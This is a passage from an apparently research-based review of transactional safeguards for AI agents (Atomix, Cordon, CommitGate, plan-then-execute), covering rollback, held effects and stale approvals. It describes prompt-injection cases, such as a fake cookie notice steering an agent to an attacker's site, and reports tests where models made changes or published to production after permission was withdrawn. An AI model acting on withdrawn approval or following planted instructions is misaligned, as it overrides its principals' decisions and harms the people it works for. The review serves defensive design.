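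Such holds need a deadline, as the Scottish freeze did. The deadline protects the supplier, but it can leave the customer with a task half done. If the holds expire after an hour, the agent might confirm the room at 59 minutes and find that the caterer's hold has lapsed before it could confirm lunch.

### Whether to check everything first

The cheque-inspired proposal requires someone to authorise the whole task before it starts, but authorisation alone would not make the task atomic. Databases usually get their all-or-nothing results by keeping effects provisional or undoable, without first proving that every step will succeed. Similarly, the householder's bank debited her account without checking that the roofer's account was open. Had it been closed, she would have got her money back. Atomicity therefore does not require a check before execution.

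It is not sufficient either. An agent might confirm that the room is available for £1,200 and lunch for £1,700, then get the charity's approval for the full £2,900. It pays for the room, but the caterer accepts a wedding on the same day before the agent can order lunch. Every check was correct when the agent made it, but the charity has a room and no food because nothing obliged the caterer to wait.

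In two-phase commit, nothing becomes final until every participant has voted yes. A participant votes yes only after it has done its work and saved it, and it cannot refuse afterwards. A caterer who gives a quote has not done the work and can still refuse the job. A signed agreement to hold the date and the price would be much closer to a vote.

Database designers have also tried a form of advance declaration. IBM's IMS database system predicted which data a transaction would use and delayed the transaction if it might conflict with one already running. IMS dropped the method in 1973, and Gray considered it simpler and more efficient to lock each item when the transaction reached it. The method's failure suggests that it was hard to list in advance all the data that even short, repetitive programs would use. It does not show that authorising an agent's task in advance is a mistake, because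 the method was meant to prevent conflicts between transactions.

Checks can still prevent a lot of wasted work. Most of System R's failed transactions came from bad input or cancellations, and a program that spots bad input before it starts has less to undo. Checks matter more before a real action, which can't be undone. The charity can quickly correct a wrong address in a draft invitation, but once the agent has sent the email, the charity can only send another to apologise.

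## Systems that hold back or undo an agent's effects

A database can keep a transfer provisional because it controls both balances. An AI agent rarely controls the airline's booking system or the recipient's inbox, and most tools act as soon as the agent calls them. Researchers have begun to put software between the agent and its tools that controls when each effect becomes final. Such software is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any way to roll back.

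Some of these systems undo an agent's actions. SagaLLM, as *POLAR* (2026) describes it, works out a compensating action for each step when it builds a workflow, then runs those actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of its actions so that a separate "undo agent" can reverse them, and uses a severity score to decide whether to commit or abort. AgentRewind restores the agent's files and working context to an earlier point but treats calls to outside services as irreversible, according to *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026). None of these methods can retrieve an email that has been sent. Atomix and Cordon also hold some effects back until the agent has finished.

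### A holiday booking in Atomix

Mohammadi and colleagues released Atomix in February 2026 and explain it using the example of an agent that books a holiday. The agent has to make three reservations, for a flight, a hotel and a hire car, and then email a confirmation. The flight hold is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can unsend the email.

Atomix lets the agent make the three reservations immediately, so the agent gets real confirmations it can use in later steps. When the agent calls the email tool, Atomix holds the call and returns a substitute reply showing that the email is queued.

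Once every call has returned, the orchestrator (the program that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls) seals the transaction. Sealing fixes the list of everything the task has read or may change. Atomix aborts on any later attempt to add a step.

If the sealed transaction commits, the reservations become final and the email goes out. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. The traveller still pays the hotel's cancellation fee, and Atomix reports that charge to the operator instead of recording a clean abort.

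Atomix chooses the treatment from a label on each effect:

| Effect class | Example | When the tool acts | What happens on abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing a database record | At once | Atomix runs a compensating action |
| Reversible with cost | Booking a hotel that charges for cancellation | At once | Atomix cancels, but the fee remains |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | At commit | Atomix discards the change |
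| Irreversible and gated | Sending an email or a bank transfer | At commit | Atomix discards the request |

Atomix also has an optional class for services that accept an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiver recognise a repeated request and not perform it twice. Some payment services accept these keys, and Atomix lets calls to them run immediately.

In the charity's case, Atomix would have cancelled the room, at a cost of £200, and discarded the queued invitations.

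### When a transaction may commit

Two agents may work on the same booking at once, so Atomix needs a rule about order. It gives each piece of work a number, and for each resource, such as one hotel reservation, it keeps another number called the frontier. The orchestrator may raise a resource's frontier to 7 only when every transaction numbered below 7 that touches the resource has committed or aborted. A sealed transaction T may commit only if

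frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r on its sealed list,

where e(T) is the highest number attached to anything T has read or affected.

Suppose transaction 6 is cancelling a hotel reservation while transaction 7 is changing the reservation's dates. Transaction 7 has to wait for 6. If 6 commits, the information that 7 read is out of date, so Atomix aborts 7 and retries it from the new state. A transaction about a different hotel does not wait for either.

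Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with four agents that tried to cancel and modify the same shop orders. Over 100 runs, Atomix allowed no conflicting changes, while the same agents without protection made about five per run. Locking the whole workflow also prevented conflicts, but made agents wait even when they were working on different orders.

The guarantee assumes that every call with an effect passes through an adapter, a small piece of code that describes the tool to Atomix. It also assumes that this description is correct and that the orchestrator raises the frontiers at the right time. When the researchers deliberately raised the frontiers too early, all 200 test transactions committed out of order, and when they never raised them, all 200 got stuck. The prototype runs as a single process on one computer, and the researchers do not claim that the guarantees would survive crashes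 across several machines.

Atomix also does not check whether a task makes sense. In another test, it committed all 22 transactions that broke a rule about their content. After the researchers added a check just before commit, it committed none of them. The charity would need such a check to compare the £3,300 total with its £3,000 budget.

### How Atomix performed

The main test used τ-bench retail, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests for a simulated shop. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The researchers made tool calls fail at random, either before the tool acted or after it had acted but before the reply arrived. They also introduced timeouts, duplicate deliveries and failures during compensation. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no stray or duplicate effects.

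| Method | No faults (10 runs) | 10% of calls fail (30 runs) | 30% of calls fail (30 runs) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 60% | 40% | 3% |
| Saga-style compensation | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| No transactions | 50% | 27% | 0% |

Three other methods scored between 3% and 7% at the highest fault rate, where a task with five tool calls would have only a 17% chance of avoiding a fault. The researchers chose this extreme rate to stress-test the methods and do not present it as typical.

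Checkpoint replay saves the workflow's state and, after a failure, reruns the workflow from that point. At the 30% fault rate, it succeeded in 16 runs and Atomix in 17, which is a statistical tie. The two also tied in a larger comparison of 114 runs each at the 10% rate. When faults came in bursts, Atomix succeeded in 67% of runs and the agent without transactions in 60%, so Atomix's advantage over that agent nearly disappeared. The researchers built their own versions of the other methods for the experiment, so the results do not rank commercial products.

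Replay has a weakness that this benchmark mostly does not expose. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) explains that replaying a failed task assumes the program will do the same thing again and that repeating it is harmless. But an agent may choose differently the second time, and its tool calls may repeat effects that have already happened.

In the email test, each method had 500 chances to send an email from a task that later aborted, 100 for each of five causes, including tool failures and timeouts. The researchers set up a real mail server to receive the emails. Atomix released none, checkpoint replay 200, saga-style compensation 400, and the unprotected agent all 500. In a matching set of 500 tasks that should have gone ahead, every method delivered every email, so Atomix was not just blocking all emails.

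Two older methods, try-confirm-cancel and a combination of locks, a log and rollback, also released none of the invalid emails. The researchers had written special code to make both hold email, about 50 lines per tool for the first and 30 for the second, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter. The result therefore supports holding irreversible effects until commit, which several designs can do. The case for Atomix in particular is that it needs less code and also handles conflicts between agents.

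### Cordon and the outage report

Atomix mainly helps when something breaks or two tasks conflict. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) considers tasks in which each step works and looks reasonable, but the steps together produce a result the user would not have allowed.

Their example is an agent that investigates an outage. It reads application logs, summarises the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a message for the on-call engineers in Slack, a workplace chat service. The logs contain an API key, which works like a password for software. Reading logs and messaging colleagues are normal tasks for this agent, but together they could send the key to people who should not have it.

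Cordon, which appeared in June 2026, handles the task in these steps:

1. The agent reads the logs, and Cordon records that the result contains a secret.
2. The agent writes its summary, and Cordon links the summary to the logs.
3. The agent saves its note in shadow state, a private version of the files. The agent can read the note back, but the real files have not changed.
4. The agent sends the Slack message, but Cordon puts it in an outbox with its destination and a record of where its contents came from.
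5. Cordon validates the whole task. It finds a path from the logs through the summary to the message, and checks whether the agent has authority to send secret material to that channel.

If the task passes, Cordon copies the note into the real files and releases the message. If it fails, Cordon discards both. It can also hold the message and ask a person to approve that one message to that one destination.

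An ordinary filter searches an outgoing message for text that looks like a key. Cordon tracks where the information came from, so rewording or encoding the key does not hide it. But this could make Cordon too cautious, because a summary that leaves out the key still comes from the logs.

Shadow state also shows what a command does. In one test, an agent ran a helper command that looked routine but added text to the settings for remote logins. In another, a clean-up command stayed inside the folder it was allowed to change but deleted far more files than the policy permitted. Cordon ran both commands on the private version, checked the resulting changes and discarded them.

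### How Cordon performed

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows by combining nine types of existing defence with five types of risk. An agent with no protection carried out the forbidden effect in all 45. Defences adapted from existing approaches stopped 14 in time, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

Cordon's score of 45 out of 45 is good evidence that it can catch the kinds of problem it was designed for, although a system that stopped every task would have scored the same. The score is weaker evidence about problems in general, because the same team chose the risks and built both Cordon and the adapted defences.

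To test whether Cordon interfered with harmless work, the researchers ran an agent with and without it on parts of two standard benchmarks. On τ-bench, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a small gain that they treat as noise. On Terminal-Bench, which sets command-line tasks, it scored 100% both times.

On the risky workflows, Cordon made 45 approval requests under a test policy of approving everything, and 36 under a policy of rejecting risky actions. Average task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds under the first policy and fell to 23.6 under the second, because rejected tasks ended early. We can infer little from these figures about how often Cordon would interrupt someone during ordinary work.

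*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives some idea of that burden from a separate experiment. It replayed 1,209 recorded agent runs that contained no attack and counted how often the agent would have paused if a rule required approval for every action the user could not undo exactly. The rule would have paused the agent about 1.6 times per run, and only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have had no interruption. Holding several effects and asking about them together might reduce the interruptions, although a longer request is also harder to read properly.

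In 15 trials of scripted failures, Cordon rolled back local changes in a median of about four milliseconds, and the task could resume every time. A standard reset command in Git, which programmers use to track versions of files, left a median of 73 differences behind.

These protections apply only to tools whose effects Cordon can observe. Cordon either blocks an unsupported tool or records that the tool fell outside its protection. Once it has released a Slack message, it cannot retrieve the message, but it can keep a record for later compensation.

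### A looser meaning of atomic

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, use "semantic atomicity" for something less demanding. Their agent analyses data in cycles. In each cycle, it explores the data, runs code and validates the result. If the result passes, the agent keeps the cycle's work. Otherwise it discards that work and tries again, up to two times.

This helped on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks. With the same model, their agent scored 74.6% and Anthropic's commercial agent, Claude Code, scored 64.0%. On one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts could affect later work.

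But each cycle commits separately, so the agent can keep the results of six cycles and fail on the seventh. That is reasonable for data analysis, where a cleaned table remains useful even if the final chart is wrong. The same method would leave the traveller with her ticket and no visa. The experiments involved no bookings, payments or messages.

*LegacyWorld* (2026) uses "atomicity" in another sense, as a score for results. Its atomicity rate is the share of runs that either complete the task properly or fail without leaving unwanted changes. A very cautious agent can score highly while finishing almost nothing, so the benchmark reports completed tasks separately.

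### Who can see a provisional effect

The hotel in the Atomix example learns about the reservation as soon as the agent makes it, so outsiders can react to the booking, as they can to the unfinished steps of a saga. Atomix can stop its own later transactions from committing based on outdated information, but it has no control over the hotel or its other guests.

Cordon hides more of a task's unfinished work. Nobody outside the task sees its shadow files or receives a message that is still in the outbox. The agent can still see this work, which it needs to continue. This privacy is possible because Cordon can make a second version of a file, which an agent cannot do with a hotel room.

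*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reviews both systems along with four others. It describes a supplier who acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it. The withdrawal cancels the offer but does not reverse what the supplier has done. None of the six systems controls such reactions, and the only general protection is to keep outsiders from seeing the effect too early.

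Waghmare and Sufi reach a similar conclusion. They say a change can be undone exactly only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the user already has the power to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A hotel booking fails the last condition almost immediately, because the hotel sees it.

Even a private file can be hard to restore if a colleague has edited it after the agent did. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the whole earlier version always erased the colleague's work, just as restoring the charity's old bank balance would have erased its printing payment. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the agent and the colleague had changed different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict.

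### Wrong labels

Atomix holds an email only if the adapter labels it as irreversible. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave the email tool the wrong label, Atomix released 300 of the 500 invalid emails, doing worse than checkpoint replay, which needs no labels.

When an adapter listed too few resources, Atomix could not detect when two tasks were using the same one, which led to 66 conflicts in 200 trials. Listing too many caused no conflicts, only unnecessary waiting. It is therefore safer to start with a broad list and narrow it later.

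Tool suppliers' labels are not yet good enough for this purpose. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a supplier mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or connected to outside systems. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools and found that 26% had none of these marks. One supplier accounted for 45% of the tools and had filled in every field. Without that supplier, the unmarked share was 47%. The standard also has no field for how to cancel an action or whether the tool can make a provisional hold, and a system like Atomix would need this information.

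Some labels are also misleading. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that can irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. It estimated that 70% had neither a label marking them as destructive nor a confirmation step of their own, with a plausible range of 43% to 88%. At least a tenth were labelled as safe.

Careful reviewers may disagree too. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on a scale from no effect to irreversible, and the suppliers' labels implied a different rating for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the original ratings with help from an AI system, he approved only 75. Most of his changes rated the tools as harder to undo. Some of the disagreement was about what to count, such as whether a change is still reversible if it automatically notifies someone.

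*L3M* (2026) describes a system that rates a tool's reversibility by the least reversible kind of effect the tool can have. The system accepts a declaration that the tool's effects are harder to undo than this rating implies, but will not start if they are declared easier to undo. This prevents declarations from overstating reversibility, but someone still has to describe each kind of effect correctly.

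When nobody knows the right label, it is safest to treat the effect as irreversible. But Atomix then gives the agent a substitute reply instead of a real one. If the charity's agent needs the venue's confirmation to tell the caterer where to deliver, it cannot plan lunch while the room booking is queued.

Treating more effects as irreversible also makes a task more likely to have several to release at commit, and the release can fail partway, as with the forty invitations. Atomix then retries a limited number of times, stops, and records which effects went through. Trofimov and Novikov argue that software above the tools cannot prevent partial release in general, because the tools themselves would have to take part in something like two-phase commit. *Tracking State Footprints* still listed a single reliable commit across different systems as an open question in October 2026.

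### Deciding after the work but before the effects

Both systems make their final decision after the agent has read the logs or found the prices, while the effects that would do the most lasting harm are still on hold. The cheque-inspired proposal would put the decision before the agent's first step.

Chen and colleagues argue against deciding that early, because any safeguard observes only part of what happens in a task. If it observes the same thing in a harmful history H and a harmless history H′, written π(H) = π(H′), it cannot reliably allow one and stop the other.

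Suppose two engineers each ask an agent to investigate an outage and report to the team, and only one set of logs contains an API key. The requests are identical until the agent reads the logs, so a decision made before then must either allow the key to leak or block a harmless report. Reading the logs would show which request is harmless, but that is already the first step of the task.

The argument is sound, and it is a strong reason not to treat approval at the start as final, but it does not show that such approval is useless. The engineer can decide in advance that no secrets may leave the company, and the charity can set a spending limit of £3,000. Cordon itself checks each task against permissions that someone has already given. The judgement about whether a particular message or payment falls within those permissions has to come later.

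Early checks are still useful under Atomix because they can save the user from paying cancellation fees on reservations for a task that was bound to fail.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) combines the two approaches, advance approval and a late check, in a system called EffectMatch. The user's side approves a specific outcome, and the system ties that approval to the current state of the data so that nobody can reuse it once it is stale. EffectMatch then carries out the operation provisionally and compares the actual changes with the approved ones. In a small test with twelve business tasks, it rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault and let every correct run through.

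Neither system can hold back an effect when the next step depends on someone's response to it, as with the caterer who needed to know how many guests were coming. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of negotiation, where an offer held in the outbox gets no answer.

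## Authorising a task before it starts

Atomix and Cordon leave the final decision until the agent has done most of its work. Under advance authorisation, someone looks at the whole task and permits it before the first step runs. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The reviewer sees the whole task, so she can catch steps that look harmless separately but are harmful together.
2. Nothing starts that someone would refuse later, so no refusal leaves the task half done.
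3. Nothing the agent reads along the way can widen the permission, because the permission was already complete.

If all three were true, the charity's treasurer could approve the workshop on Monday morning and think no more about it.

### What a reviewer notices

The first premise is useful only if people can tell whether a plan they see is good. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people. An agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. Three plans were sound and three had flaws. About half the participants could edit the plans before the agent carried them out.

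The researchers measured how well people's trust matched the quality of each plan, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average scores were between 0.75 and 0.97 for sound plans and between 0.03 and 0.27 for flawed ones, so most people seem to have trusted whatever plan they saw.

Editing lowered the average quality of the plans slightly, from 3.8 out of 5 to about 3.65, partly because people damaged plans that had been perfect. But it helped with one plan that had combined two payments into a single step. The agent never completed that task with the original plan, and completed it 10% to 13% of the time when people could edit the plan. The people editing were online volunteers with small bonuses at stake, and someone spending her own £3,000 might read more carefully.

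Even a careful person approving an agent's request can judge only what the request shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Uninformative requests like this contributed to the problems in 31 of the reports.

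The usual alternative is to ask about each step as the agent reaches it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found this kind of approval in 15 of 21 agent products. The reviewer sees real commands, but one programming task may involve dozens of them. In a 16-person study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three people said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Automatic approval also played a part in 80 of the 290 file reports. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or tiredness more than trust, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests.

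*Options, Not Clicks* tested a compromise in which every "Always Allow" permission has a limit. A user might let the agent send any email, but only to addresses at one company. She makes one decision in advance, and she can understand it without predicting every step the agent will take.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

The third premise matters because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence called plan-then-execute. The agent turns the user's request into a fixed list of tool calls before it reads any outside content. It then works through the list, and nothing it reads can add a call.

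*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to plan-then-execute, describes a further step in which software checks the plan against a security policy before the first call runs. Plan-then-execute is the strongest form of advance authorisation when it includes either that check or a person's approval. The software enforces the third premise, so the defence does not depend on the model ignoring the planted instructions.

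Suppose a user tells her agent to send today's schedule to her boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. An attacker who hides instructions in a calendar invitation cannot make the agent email anyone else or delete anything. But he can still change the email's text, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge, because it comes from the calendar.

This weakness is more serious when the agent is paying someone. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a task from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, in which the agent has to pay a bill that is in a file. The agent can plan in advance to read the file and then send the money, but the payee and the amount come from the file. Someone who approves that plan has in effect signed a blank cheque that anyone able to edit the file can fill in.

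Many tasks also need plans with alternatives. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The model that writes the plan never sees the screen, so it has to specify in advance what to do in each situation that might arise. The average plan had 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, and about half of it was there only as a fallback. Foerster and colleagues point out that someone can inspect such a plan before it runs, but few people would read that much code to approve one task.

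Each branch also gives an attacker a possible target. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that outside content can influence which existing branch runs, although it cannot add a new one. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a branch for handling cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The third premise is therefore true only in the narrow sense that outside content cannot widen the permission. It can still steer the agent towards the most harmful action the permission already allows.

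### When later steps depend on earlier ones

The price of a fixed plan is that the agent cannot respond to what it finds. Li and colleagues built 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan partway through. For example, a website might ask the user to log in with a code that it has just emailed to her, when the plan did not include opening her inbox. They gave the agents several defences against prompt injection, including CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program, and DRIFT, which starts with a plan but can revise it. These are the results with the model GPT-4o:

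| Defence | Tasks completed when nobody attacked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL blocked every attack but did no useful work, and it also scored zero for useful work with the three other models in the main comparison. The researchers had chosen tasks that a fixed plan would struggle with, so the result does not show how often the problem arises in practice. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks needed replanning, but the researchers consider AgentDojo too simple to be realistic. They also told every agent not to ask the user for confirmation, so they did not test the obvious remedy of asking her for a new approval.

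Foerster and colleagues got better results by writing plans with many branches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, when it could look at the screen as it worked. When a planner had to write the whole plan in advance, the system completed 31 of those tasks on its first attempt and 62 within five attempts. Retrying up to five times may be acceptable for changing a font, but not for making a bank transfer.

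Wang and colleagues argue that a user cannot specify every permission in advance, because new sub-goals emerge as the agent works. Their argument also undermines the second premise. An agent with a fixed plan might book a room, reach a login page that the plan did not cover, and have to stop with the task half done because the approval was too rigid.

### One deployment under three arrangements

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to fix a fault in its checkout page, test the fix and publish it to the live site. The release manager gives permission at 9:00. At 10:00 she withdraws it, because a sale is about to start and she doesn't want any changes. The agent is ready to publish at 10:05.

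| Arrangement | What the manager reviews | Requests to her | What her withdrawal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the full plan | A list of steps, before the fix exists | One | Nothing, unless some software looks at the approval again |
| Approval of each step | Each edit and test, then the finished fix | Perhaps dozens | Blocks later steps, but not a publication she approved at 9:58 |
| Commit-time check | Nothing new | None | Blocks the publication at 10:05 |

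The first two arrangements let a person make a decision. A commit-time check lets software confirm, at the moment the site changes, that her decision still holds for this exact publication. The check cannot replace her permission or show whether the fix is any good.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found the weakness described in the first two rows in LangChain and OpenHands, two popular kits for building agents. After someone approves an action, neither kit rechecks the approval or the state of the outside world before running the action.

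### How a permission goes stale

The unwanted publication at 10:05 would be a time-of-check to time-of-use failure, in which a system checks something and acts on the result after the thing has changed. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this weakness in 66 AgentDojo tasks that each needed at least two tool calls. They counted a task as vulnerable if an early call read something and a later call relied on it not having changed. They found 56 vulnerable tasks, though this means only that a failure was possible in each.

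They then combined three defences. One reworded the user's request to discourage risky plans, one monitored tool calls for risky pairs, and one fused each of those pairs into a single call. The share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap between check and use fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds.

The monitor caught at most 25% of the vulnerable sequences, so most of the benefit to timing came from fusing the calls. But fusing helps only with checks the agent makes itself, just before it acts. The manager gave her approval an hour before the publication, so fusing calls would not cover that gap.

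An agent can also keep a permission after it no longer needs it. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, calls this "lingering authority" and describes a system that removes each permission as soon as the agent finishes the subtask that needed it. If the shop's agent needs customer records to reproduce the fault, it should lose access to them once it has done so. Approving a whole task tends to leave every permission in place until the end. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying inside the workspace users had opened to them.

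### What must be true when the effect happens

Santos-Grueiro proposes that a service should make a change only if a complete, current justification exists at that moment. Suppose an agent wants to change the status of support ticket 42. The justification has five conditions:

1. The approval is still in force and covers this exact change.
2. The facts behind the approval are still true. For instance, the ticket is still at version 7.
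3. Everything that had to happen first has happened, such as another agent finishing its part.
4. The request matches the approval in its target, operation and content. An approval for ticket 42 does not cover ticket 99.
5. The route is still open, so nobody has cancelled the line of work that the request came from.

All five must be true of the same approval. In Santos-Grueiro's example, someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, perhaps because the customer added a comment. Someone gives approval 4 for the new version and later withdraws it, but nobody withdraws approval 3.

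| | Still in force? | Matches the ticket's current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, for version 7 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4, for version 8 | No | Yes |

A program that checks the two conditions separately will find an approval in force (number 3) and an approval for the current version (number 4). Both facts are correct and up to date, but the only person who approved a change to version 8 has changed their mind.

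The mistake is a matter of logical order. Let J stand for an approval together with its evidence, and c for a condition. The faulty program tests whether

∀c ∃J: J meets c,

which means that for every condition there is some approval that meets it. It should test whether

∃J ∀c: J meets c,

which means that there is some approval that meets every condition.

Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, labels each piece of evidence with the approval it belongs to and rejects any mixture of evidence from different approvals. One valid approval is enough, so if two managers approve a change and one withdraws, the change can still go ahead. A computer-checked proof shows that CommitGate never accepts such a mixture if the services supplying the evidence are honest and every change passes through the check. The mixed-approval problem appeared only in cases constructed for the study, but simpler failures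 have occurred in real products.

### Failures in real products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for three products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. A security advisory is a notice that describes a flaw and the version that fixes it. To be included, an advisory had to involve a real approval or policy and a lasting effect outside the scope of that approval or policy.

In five cases, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw's agent would still run a script a user had approved after someone had rewritten it. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the product did. Cursor showed users a command but hid some of its arguments. After a user approved a plugin at one fixed version, Claude Code could install a different version from a branch with the same name.

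Thirteen of the 17 advisories were about OpenClaw, so they do not show how common such flaws are across the industry. Rechecking whether an approval is still in force would not be enough, because in the twelve cases without a change, the approval was as valid as it had ever been. The software needed to compare the approval with the action.

### Whether agents notice a withdrawn approval

An agent might not need a separate check if it noticed on its own that it no longer had permission. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks that involved changing records. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions.

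In some runs the agent received no signal. In others it received a notice, or had a tool that it could use to look up the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the task with an unauthorised change when no commit-time check stood in the way:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
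| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's misuse filter blocked the other runs.

The design of the test partly explains the first column. In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, the agent could not discover the change, so even a perfectly careful agent would have failed if it finished the task. In the other 14, it could have discovered the change by rereading the record, but the four models with complete results still made unauthorised changes in 8 to 13 of those runs.

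Notices worked well for the three stronger models. The status tool helped only when an agent used it, and only GPT usually did, in 34 of its 36 runs. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the notice came too late because Qwen had sent the change at the same time as its preparatory request.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss actions that an agent takes after losing permission. In a separate test on three shop tasks from τ-bench, the customer's permission disappeared just before the agent changed the order or account. Four of the models made the change anyway in all twelve of their runs, and the benchmark gave them full marks every time because it checks only the final state of the shop's database.

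A test with OpenHands was closer to the shop's deployment. Agents fixed two old bugs in a Python library, tested the fixes and published them. In some runs the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to production, the live version. When the publishing service checked only that the code repository had not changed, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published without permission in all 12 of their runs, and their code passed its tests. When the service also checked the approval, it blocked all 12 attempts.

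After those refusals, the agents published to a separate staging area in 11 runs and stopped in one run. The instructions named staging as the fallback and the agents had permission to use it, so the result does not show that agents would find an acceptable alternative by themselves. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step, even when the approval was still in force.

### What the late check costs

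Delay is a small part of the burden. CommitGate took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to make the approval decision than a simpler checker with the same evidence. The added delay would be greater for a service that currently checks nothing, since the whole exchange took 47 to 57 milliseconds, but that is still much shorter than the 1.77 seconds that Lilienthal and Hong measured between an agent's tool calls.

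Unnecessary refusals are a bigger problem. In one of Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, each of the five models asked for approval of two changes to the same ticket at once, and the approver approved both when the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, which made the second approval out of date. LangChain made the second change anyway, while the protected version refused it.

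A task can therefore invalidate its own advance approval by making progress. If the approver had meant to allow both changes, the refusal was unnecessary and left the task partly done. An approval should depend only on the facts that matter to it. The charity's approval to pay the caterer should depend on the menu, the date and the price, and should remain valid when the approved room payment changes the charity's balance.

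A late check also cannot prevent partial execution if the treasurer withdraws her approval after the agent has paid for the room. Santos-Grueiro does not claim to solve this, but did combine CommitGate with Atomix. Atomix's own checks let through all ten test publications, including six whose approval had expired or was gone. The combination allowed the four with valid approval and blocked the other six.

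### The timing of a cheque

With a cheque, giving permission and checking are separate steps. By signing on Monday, the householder saves herself a trip to the bank on Thursday, but when the cheque arrives, her bank still has to check that she hasn't stopped it and that there is enough money. The bank in *Simms* overlooked its customer's stop instruction, which is much the same mistake as a publishing service makes when it doesn't check the approval again.

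An agent's permission should work the same way. The treasurer can approve the purpose, the suppliers and the spending limit before the agent starts, which spares her dozens of prompts. Software should then check each payment against that approval as it becomes final. If the agent needs something outside the approval, it should ask her again.

When the release manager stops the agent, the stop has to apply to every pending permission. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that a stop cancel all open approval requests, so that a late answer has no effect. Otherwise, she could stop the deployment at 10:00 and a colleague could restart it at 10:10 by tapping "approve" on an old notification.

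An owner cannot always stop a task instantly. When one service keeps the approvals and another makes the changes, CommitGate's approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permit, which works until it expires even if the owner has withdrawn the approval behind it. The permit resembles a cheque under the Geneva rules in this respect, although the permits in the tests lasted no more than ten seconds.

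For a task with several payments, such as the workshop, the last check should come while the venue and the caterer are both still holding the date, so that the treasurer can change her mind about both.

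## A fixed budget: caps, reservations and estimates

When the charity's treasurer approves a workshop for up to £3,000, she may mean that the agent must stop once it has spent that much. Or she may mean that £3,000 has been set aside in the account so that nobody else can spend it. Either could be called a fixed budget, but only the second lets the agent pay for the room and be sure the money for lunch will still be there.

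### Limits that hold money and limits that don't

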